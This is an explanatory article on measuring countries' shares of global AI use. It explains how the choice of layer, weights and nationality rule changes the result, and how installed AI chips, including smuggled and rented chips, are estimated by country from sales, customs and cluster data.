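# Measuring national shares of global AI use across chips, clouds and models

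## Define the share before measuring it

A country's share of global AI use is the part of a measured quantity of AI use or supply that a stated rule assigns to that country. The quantity might be chips, dollars, people or tokens, which are the small units of text that language models read and write. If two analysts choose different quantities or rules, one can correctly calculate a US share of 30% and the other 90% from the same activity, so they need to define the share before measuring it.

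Governments want to know their share of global AI use because they expect to gain income, alliances and security when other countries build on their technology, but there is no official statistic for it. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), commits the US government to having American AI "adopted worldwide". According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan judges the race by market share.

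Official statistics do not yet meet these ambitions. Vipin Arora (2026), director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, announced in June 2026 that the bureau would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. These will cover production in the United States, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use, so they could supply only one country's part of a world total. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, point out that national accounts were not designed to track this kind of activity. The gap is wider for purchases. According to Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy, and existing surveys tend to group those purchases with other software. Anyone who wants to measure a national share therefore has to use proxies,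 which are observable quantities that stand in for ones analysts cannot observe.

### From the app to the chip

A hypothetical firm in Indonesia gives its staff an app for summarising contracts. When an employee pastes in a contract, the app adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to a language model through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. Some apps send requests directly to the company that runs the model, while others use a routing platform such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models through one API.

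Software at the receiving end splits the contract into tokens, which are often parts of words. Providers count and bill a model's input and output in tokens. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that its maker set during training. It uses the input tokens to compute a likely next token, appends that token and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The Indonesian firm's app uses a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. DeepSeek may therefore have no part in handling the request and may never learn of it.

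The calculation happens in a data centre. Its operator may be a government, a company with a private cluster, or a public cloud provider that rents out computing on demand. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses this division and notes that public clouds are easier to measure than the other two. A cloud region is a place where a cloud company offers service from one or more of its data centres. The data centres contain AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend. The chips hold the model's parameters in memory and do the multiplications that produce each token. Old and new chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts often convert their counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100.

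| Layer | Its part in the request | What analysts can count |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Takes the employee's text and displays the summary | People, visits, subscriptions, firms that report using AI |
| Model | Turns input tokens into output tokens | Tokens, dollars spent on model access, downloads of open-weight models |
| Cloud | Provides the data centre and rents out the machines | Dollars of cloud revenue, cloud regions, data centres |
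| Chip | Performs the arithmetic | Chips, H100-equivalents, dollars of chip sales |

These counts do not convert neatly into one another. One employee may ask a single question a week while a colleague has an AI agent work through thousands of documents. A survey weights them equally, but a token count gives the colleague more weight. Chips are used both to train models and to answer requests, so a chip count measures capacity for both. Spending figures leave out free use. Coyle and Poquiz cite about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service in May 2025, against an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 24 in 25 users paid no subscription.

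Other authors divide the supply chain into more layers. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* has five, including a separate one for training data. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium. The US government has not settled the matter either. Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* describes much confusion over what "stack" means in the export order, and the Commerce Department asked the public whether the order's definition needed clarifying. Four layers are enough for tracing use, because helium and training data are used before anyone sends a request.

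### The share as a fraction

Let *i* stand for one item in the count, which could be a chip, a request, a data centre or a user. Each item has a weight, *w*ᵢ. Each also has an assignment, *a*ᵢ(*c*), which equals 1 if the rule gives the item to country *c* and 0 if it does not. Then:

**Share of country *c* = Σ *w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ(*c*) ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ**

A country's share is the weighted sum of the items assigned to it, divided by the weighted sum of all items. An analyst may split an item, for example by giving half of a joint venture to each partner's country, as long as the fractions for each item add up to 1. Choosing the inputs takes more work than applying the formula. The first choice is the layer (chips, clouds or models), because it determines what counts as an item.

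The choice of weights can matter as much as any other part of the definition. *The geography of AI firms*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, counts 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies, with 700 (56%) in the United States and 250 (20%) in China. A count like this gives every firm the same weight, so a chip designer the size of Nvidia counts as much as a start-up.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, calculated shares of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, first by number of projects and then by investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity. US companies operate 18% of the projects, but their share rises to 48% when weighted by investment. The Chinese share falls from 8% to 5%, though the researchers warn that public information on projects in China is thin and that they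 probably understate the Chinese share.

The formula also doesn't specify how to treat items that nobody can assign to a country. In their dataset, Richardson and colleagues could identify no operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the investment value. They kept these projects in the denominator. Dropping them would have raised the US share from 18% to 38% of projects and from 48% to 75% of value. That would be reasonable only if the missing operators had the same mix of nationalities as the known ones, which is doubtful because large US cloud companies tend to publicise their investments. It is safer to report the unknowns on a separate line.

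An analyst must also choose between measuring a stock and measuring a flow. A stock is what exists at a given date, and the main example is the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in place. A flow is what passes during a period, such as a year's chip sales or a month's tokens. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) illustrates how much the two can differ. Customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, provided 19% of the company's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and 9% in the following year. Their share of cumulative revenue since February 2023 fell less over the same twelve months, from 20% to 14%. Cumulative revenue is a crude guide to the stock of AI chips, because it includes gaming and networking products and doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. But a country's share of the stock generally lags its share of sales, because a country that stops buying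 chips keeps those it already has for at least some years.

For flows, the length of the measurement period matters more in AI than in slower-growing industries. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year, or at least 21-fold, in 2024 and 2025. Raw token counts need not grow that fast, but if they did, at a steady rate, December would hold about 24% of a calendar year's tokens and January less than 2%. More than half of the year's tokens would fall in the last quarter, so an annual share would mostly reflect those three months. Two shares measured a few months apart could differ only because of their dates.

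The remaining choice is whether to count home use, meaning use inside the country whose share the analyst is measuring. Home use belongs in the total when measuring the size of a country's AI industry, but it can obscure whose technology the rest of the world has adopted.

### Whose request is it?

The nationality rule assigns an item to a country. It can go by location, owner, maker or user. Suppose the Indonesian firm's DeepSeek model runs on Nvidia chips in a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Malaysia. A single request then has the following nationalities.

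| Nationality rule | Applied to the request | Country |
|---|---|---|
| By user | The firm that sent it | Indonesia |
| By maker (model) | DeepSeek, which trained the model | China |
| By maker (chip) | Nvidia, which designed the chips | United States |
| By owner | The cloud company that owns the data centre | China |
| By location | The site of the data centre | Malaysia |

All five answers are correct. An American official can count the request as work done on American chips, a Chinese official can claim it on two counts, and a Malaysian minister can count it as AI running in Malaysia. Even the word "maker" is ambiguous for chips, since Nvidia designs its processors in the United States and has most of them manufactured in Taiwan. Chips are usually assigned to the designer's country, and the invented cases here follow that convention.

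The Malaysian setting is realistic. Alibaba Cloud opened a data centre there in the late 2010s, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, co-launched the first phase of a complex in the state of Johor in 2022, according to The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025). The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also invested in Malaysian data centres. Two requests from the same Indonesian firm could therefore run in the same country on the same type of chip and still count for different countries under the owner rule.

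Chinese companies also rent machines that others own, so China's share depends even more on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), relying on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a plan for Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to acquire 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. China would be credited with all 36,000 chips if they were counted by user and none if they were counted by owner.

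Liu and Turobov, who work at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, offer a useful pair of terms for this. A firm's *headquarters territory* is the jurisdiction where it has its head office. The *production territory* is the place where the activity itself goes on, whether a domestic or a foreign firm carries it out. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland account for nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern: one position through its own firms and four through its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips for other companies. (A position here means that a country takes part in an element of the chain at all. Several firms supplying the same element count once, so these figures cannot serve as market shares.)

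For the data centre in Malaysia, China is the headquarters territory and Malaysia is the production territory. The owner and maker rules assign shares by headquarters, and the location rule assigns them by production. The user rule uses neither, because it concerns demand.

Liu and Turobov caution, "Neither connection alone establishes government control." Richardson and colleagues explain that a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to answer official requests for data wherever the data are stored. Malaysia and China could therefore both assert authority over the Indonesian firm's request. Which would prevail depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements, none of which a share measures.

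The choice of rule should follow from the question. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three levels: the amount of AI computing on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. In their data on nine large cloud providers, a country's standing varies with the level, and they conclude that the relevant level depends on what a government is trying to achieve. A government that fears a foreign court order has reason to look at owners. If it fears an export ban on chips, the vendor's nationality is more informative. For jobs, electricity and water, the relevant level is location.

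Nvidia, for example, changed its rule for assigning revenue to a location. In its annual filing signed in February 2025, it broke down revenue by the customer's billing location. During the following fiscal year, it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which it considers a better picture of where its revenue comes from, and recalculated the earlier years. The same $130.5 billion in sales therefore has two official breakdowns.

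| Nvidia revenue, fiscal year to January 2025 | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3bn (47%) | $77.5bn (59%) |
| Singapore | $23.7bn (18%) | no separate line |
| Taiwan | $20.6bn (16%) | $23.6bn (18%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1bn (13%) | $25.0bn (19%) |
| Other | $7.9bn (6%) | $4.4bn (3%) |

The American and Chinese shares both rose, mostly because Singapore dropped out. Customers had centralised their invoicing there, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue. China's share fell by ten percentage points under a constant rule, but comparing the 13% in the old filing with the 9% in the new one would show a fall of only four.

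The new rule does not assign sales to the final user's country either. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

### Three workloads and ten answers

An invented world with only three AI workloads lets us apply all the rules to complete data. Workload A uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, many of them open-weight. Workload B uses GPT, from the US company OpenAI.

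| | Workload A | Workload B | Workload C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | US start-up | German firm | Chinese firm |
| Model | Qwen | GPT | DeepSeek |
| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Data centre | Amazon, in Virginia | Microsoft, in Ireland | Chinese cloud company, in China |
| Tokens | 60 million | 30 million | 10 million |
| Price per million tokens | $0.30 | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Spending | $18 | $90 | $3 |

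The workloads total 100 million tokens and $111 of spending. By chip designer, the United States gets workloads A and B, which account for (60 + 30) ÷ 100, or 90%, of tokens. By model maker, it gets only B, which accounts for 30% of tokens but $90 ÷ $111, or 81%, of spending. The other shares are calculated the same way.

| Nationality rule | US share, tokens | US share, dollars | China's share, tokens | China's share, dollars |
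|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 90% | 97% | 10% | 3% |
| Cloud owner | 90% | 97% | 10% | 3% |
| Location of data centre | 60% | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| User | 60% | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| Model maker | 30% | 81% | 70% | 19% |

The US share in this world ranges from 16% to 97% depending on how it is defined, and better data would not narrow the range because everything about this world is already known. In the model-maker row, someone could cite the 70% share of tokens to claim that Chinese AI dominates, or cite the dollars to claim the opposite.

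The gap between 30% and 81% comes from price alone. A GPT token in this example costs ten times as much as a Qwen token, so a count in dollars gives it ten times the weight. Counting dollars makes sense for measuring the income that AI generates, and it may capture something about quality, since the German firm chose to pay more, but it is a poor guide to the volume of use. If OpenAI cut its price to $1 and all three customers kept making the same requests to the same models, the US share of dollars would drop from 81% to 59%.

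Another weakness of a dollar share by model maker is that it may count money the maker never receives. The $18 that the US start-up spends on Qwen goes to Amazon, which runs the model. Alibaba may receive nothing, since anyone can download an open-weight model. The table's 19% for China therefore measures spending on Chinese models, and some of that money may not reach the companies that make them. If Alibaba earns nothing from workload A and DeepSeek collects the full $3 from workload C, OpenAI's $90 is 97% of what model makers earn.

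Excluding each country's home market changes the shares again. Without the American user, workloads B and C remain, and the US share of tokens by model maker rises from 30% to 75%. Without the Chinese user, A and B remain, and China's share is 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because they have different denominators, so comparing them directly would be misleading. A fair comparison needs a common group of users, such as everyone outside both countries. In this example, that group is one German firm, and the US share is 100% by chip designer, cloud owner and model maker, but 0% by location because the chips are in Ireland.

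## Count installed AI chips by country

No international body keeps a register of the world's AI chips. Many of the national shares people cite come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open data on the AI industry. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold, converts them into H100-equivalents and divides the total among owners and, separately, among countries. China's share is about 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the Epoch dataset, while the US share stays between 70% and 80%.

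### From company accounts to chip sales

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. The companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) sets out a separate estimation method for each.

For AMD, for example, the researchers estimate chip sales from revenue. AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data centre business, which includes ordinary server processors as well as its Instinct AI chips, but it has disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. The researchers spread that sum over the four quarters, split each quarter's revenue among the Instinct models then on sale, and divide each model's revenue by its estimated price. The MI300X sold for somewhere between $10,000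 and $15,000, so if it had been the only Instinct model sold that year, $5 billion would have meant about 333,000 to 500,000 chips. Because these inputs are uncertain, the researchers run the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation), then report the median and the spread.

They treat Nvidia similarly, using fuller disclosures about its recent chip generations. Estimating Google's chips takes an extra step because Google buys its TPUs through another chip company, Broadcom, and publishes no volumes. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its managers have said custom accelerators make up 65–70% of such revenue, which implies $8–8.5 billion. The researchers estimate Google's share of that amount and divide it by a price per TPU calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

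Amazon deploys its Trainium chips in its own data centres, so You and colleagues cannot count them from sales. They start with two campuses that serve Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggest that the two sites hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The researchers judge this to be about half of all Trainium2 chips and estimate a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

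For Huawei, the researchers rely on outside analysts, who disagree. Most put 2024 shipments of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported only 200,000. For 2025, the researchers estimate 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, excluding those Huawei built with processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC or imported memory. The Huawei estimate needs particular care in a national comparison because any error in it directly changes China's share.

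### One unit for unlike chips

To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI uses their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)**

For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, the comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic instead. The values for the B200 and the two Huawei chips in the table below are approximate. They come from dividing Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity by its estimates of chip numbers.

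| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 0.8 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | about 0.7 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | about 0.35 |

Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents matters even within one product line. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing capacity shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

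A peak specification is the speed a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data. In practice they often wait, because a chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, and a large model runs on many chips that must exchange results. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures China's stock in the same unit but warns against relying on operations per second alone. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of performance at inference (running a trained model), the Inference Performance Index, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On this index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

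Rated chip speeds can overstate or understate China's computing capacity. Huawei's chips may be slower in practice than their rated speed. The rated speed of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, probably understates how useful the chip is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's legal H20 imports at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, when an actual H100 cost something over $20,000. Scarcity may explain part of the premium, but the H20 also has fast memory, which is valuable for inference (answering requests) and which H100-equivalents don't count. A country's share of H100-equivalents is therefore only a first approximation of its share of inference capacity.

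### Owners and locations

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners explorer, released in April 2026, follows the owner rule. Epoch AI uses vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases to assign chips to companies. It assigns chips that an AI developer rents to the cloud company, so the explorer attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic few of the chips they use. It groups all chips apparently sold to companies based in mainland China into a single Chinese category.

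According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of cumulative AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total, which implies roughly 20 million worldwide.

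Locating installed chips requires data other than Nvidia's revenue by country, because a customer's billing address and headquarters may both be in a different country from its chips.

Customs records come closer to showing where chips are installed, but they miss chips that stay in the country that made them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026, which combines customs records with data on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

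Customs product codes are much broader than "AI chip". OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses the code for processors and controllers, which covered $304 billion of world imports in 2023. That total includes more than AI chips, and one of the leading importers was Hong Kong, which re-exports many of the goods. Analysts using these records have to separate AI hardware from the rest and subtract re-exports.

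Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, use price to identify AI hardware. The customs code for servers includes general-purpose machines, but Indonesian and Malaysian server shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. They argue that only AI servers cost that much. The test works for bulk flows, but the average can be misleading when a shipment combines cheap and expensive machines.

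Epoch AI also maintains a database of large clusters, groups of AI chips that work together at one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper accompanying the database, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the clusters' combined performance and China had 15%.

| Dataset | Date | Rule | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Imports | October 2026, chips since 2022 | Location | 72% | about 10% |
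| AI Chip Owners | April 2026, for the end of 2025 | Owner | at least 71% | just over 5% |
| Large clusters | 2025 | Location | about 75% | about 15% |

The US figures of 72% and 71% are close partly by coincidence. The 71% covers only five companies, so including other American owners would raise it, and it includes chips that those five keep in data centres abroad.

For China, counting chips by owner or by location should give similar results, because Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China. Much of the gap between 5% and 10% probably comes from smuggled chips, which the owners dataset leaves out but customs data can include if the shipment reaches a Chinese port under the right customs code.

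The 15% is harder to reconcile. The cluster database contains only sites that somebody has found evidence for, and its coverage is uneven. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted the same data and describes the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The database also misses chips in other countries, so the Chinese gaps alone don't show whether China's true share is above 15%. The share also depends on which entries are counted. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned data page, counted only the 482 of 786 clusters with confirmed locations and performance and got 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China.

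Part of the difference may be real change between the dates. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country's share would halve in seven months if it kept all its chips but bought no more. For claims about where chips are now, the October 2026 estimate of 72% and 10% is the best of the three because it is the most recent and is not limited to known clusters.

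### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. Epoch AI estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing capacity in China.

The estimate combines evidence from both ends of the trade. The researchers collected indictments and press investigations at the export end about chips that left legitimate supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's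 sites. The researchers treat the missing 50,000 as possible diversion.

The estimate assumes that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all chip diversion to China, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. It also discounts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers obtain without a vendor. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Its median is 700,000 chips, with an even wider interval than the other estimate. The published figure of 660,000 is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

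Other estimates are similar in size but not fully independent of each other. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI's vendor model also builds on the think tank's work. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. This is compatible with the 660,000 figure because many of the chips were B200s, which each count for more than one H100-equivalent.

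To correct the owner share, an analyst can move the smuggled chips into the Chinese category. The world total stays the same because the sales data already include these Nvidia chips. Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | just over 5% |
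| 290,000 | about 6.5% |
| 660,000 | about 8% |
| 1.6 million | about 12.5% |

Using the median gives a corrected owner share within about two percentage points of the 10% from customs data. Differences in date and coverage could easily explain the remaining gap.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be around 2 million H100-equivalents at the average power use of the world's stock in early 2026, and more if most of the chips are recent and efficient. This is above the top of Epoch AI's range, though it also covers most of 2026. If the new figure is right, China's share by location is probably higher than the owner data suggest, even after the correction.

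### When two customs offices disagree

Trade records offer a separate check on smuggling, since each international sale should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At the value per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. These may overlap with the chips in the smuggling estimate, so the two numbers should not be added.

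Chinese records show 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two countries follow different recording rules. China records where goods were made, and Taiwan records where it sends them, according to Nanos and colleagues. If Taiwan ships a server to a dealer in Malaysia who forwards it to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan.

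The same rule could produce part of the Malaysian gap without any crime. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a trader in Hong Kong, who resells it in Shanghai. China would record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. AI servers made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia, on the other hand, might not show up in the gap at all. The $3.2 billion is therefore a reason to suspect smuggling, but it can't be used as a minimum or a maximum for the amount smuggled.

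Comparing server codes cannot correct errors caused by false declarations. In October 2026, Malaysia reported intercepting $12.2 million of servers with AI chips that the sender had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the shipment had got through, neither the exporting nor the importing country would have recorded it as servers.

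Counting individual shipments avoids some of these problems but finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. The count covers six months of government records and includes only chips named in the documents, so C4ADS considers it almost certainly too low.

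The US figure can also be too high. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips reaching China. If an exporter misdeclares such a shipment, the chips remain in the US total after they have left the country.

### Chips in storage and chips for rent

A country's buyers can own chips that are not in use there. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 5 November that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong. The US had allowed licensed sales, but China had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly half of the 1.2 million or so that China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

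The effect of these chips on China's share depends on the counting method. A count by owner would include them if Chinese companies have already bought them. Nvidia's accounts combine Hong Kong with China, while mainland customs records would exclude the chips until they cross the border. A count of working capacity would also exclude them. An analyst should list them separately with the date, since one decision in Beijing could move them all.

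Export licences are an even less direct measure of installed chips. In March 2026, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* estimated that new US rules could permit the export of up to one million chips to China. Crawford reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee. Yet by November, several of China's largest internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each.

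Delays are a milder form of the same problem. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Epoch AI notes that installation takes further weeks or months after the hardware reaches its owner. If every chip took three months to go from sale to operation, and the total capacity ever sold kept growing 3.3-fold a year, about a quarter of it would be idle at any time. This would change national shares only if the delay differed between countries, for example if American data centres had to wait longer for electricity than Chinese ones.

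Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Megaspeed and Aolani both have data centres in Malaysia, and Crawford cites reports that they provide AI cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. Aolani plans a cluster of 36,000 B200s for ByteDance. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster would equal about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 7–8% of China's legal and domestic stock at the end of 2025. The location rule counts it as Malaysia's. Neither the owners dataset nor the smuggling estimate counts rented capacity as China's.

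Until recently, Chinese companies could generally rent computing abroad legally. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced licensing requirements for certain advanced chips and for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. If the rule works, Chinese companies' share of use will fall while every count by location stays the same. Because there is no reliable total for offshore use, analysts who want to know China's share by user should list known offshore contracts separately and warn that the list is incomplete.

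### Shares by designer

Counting by designer avoids most of these difficulties, because a chip's designer stays the same when the chip is smuggled or rented. It also produces the most lopsided result. You et al. estimate that Huawei's AI chips came to 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Together, these are between 3% and 4% of a world stock of 20 to 22 million H100-equivalents, and American companies designed the rest of the chips in the dataset. The true Chinese share is somewhat higher, because the dataset leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

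Huawei is not closing the gap. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the company would produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia that year, and that the figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. Huawei's share of world production would be lower still, since the total also includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were nearly three times Huawei's combined output for 2024 and 2025.

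Whether China still relies mainly on American AI chips depends partly on how many were smuggled in. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused in 2025. Huawei's chips provide 710,000 H100-equivalents, about 60% of the 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production. But if another 660,000 H100-equivalents came in illegally, nearly all of them Nvidia's, Huawei's share falls to just under 40% and American designs are again in the majority.

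China's share also depends on how many chips Huawei made, which is uncertain. If Huawei had made only the 200,000 chips in the Commerce Department's figure for 2025, with the same mix of models, its output that year would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents lower. China's overall share by owner would fall by nearly two percentage points, from just over 5% to between 3% and 4%.

### A country with more chips than the world

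The simplest way to check a country's chip count is to compare it with an estimate of the world total. A 2025 ranking credited the United Arab Emirates with 23 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's sales database put the global total at just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The UAE figure is about 150% of that total, which is impossible for one country. It also exceeds the global total of 20 to 22 million implied by later estimates for the end of 2025.

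Electricity use provides another check on the chip counts. The Decoder reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. At the same efficiency, 23 million would need more than 15 gigawatts, about three times the city's consumption.

If the United States has 72% of the 15 million H100-equivalents and China has 10%, all other countries share the remaining 18%, or 2.7 million. That is the most the UAE could have had, even if Europe, Japan, India and the rest of the Gulf had none. The UAE figure was more than eight times as large.

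The most likely explanation is that the ranking included planned sites. Epoch AI's cluster database lists both planned and existing sites, and a Federal Reserve chart shows planned expansion through 2030. Federal Reserve staff included some planned clusters with no stated year in the chart's 2030 total. Adding up the whole database without filtering by status and date gives a forecast. A total this large for the UAE is conceivable as a forecast but not as the stock installed in 2025.

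Counting planned sites also distorts the ranking of countries. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because there was too little information about Chinese projects. A ranking that includes announcements will therefore favour governments and companies that publicise their plans, and it may put a small country with one enormous project ahead of China. The correction is to count only sites that were operating on a stated date, then check that the country totals do not add up to more than the world total.

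### Capacity, dependence and use

Chip shares are good evidence of where large AI workloads could run. They also show dependence on a supplier, especially in counts by designer. Crawford cites a Reuters report that new US limits on overseas access could delay some Chinese model releases, as one would expect if Chinese developers rely on American chips they don't own. Counts by designer miss the dependence on Taiwan, however, where much of the manufacturing takes place. Epoch AI traced chips through the Chinese and US economies and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

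Estimating use from capacity is much harder. The large American technology companies rent chips to customers, train their own models, and run products such as search and advertising recommendations. Epoch AI calls the relative size of these three activities "quite unclear". A chip counts the same toward the US share whether it selects advertisements for Meta or answers questions from a hospital in Kenya.

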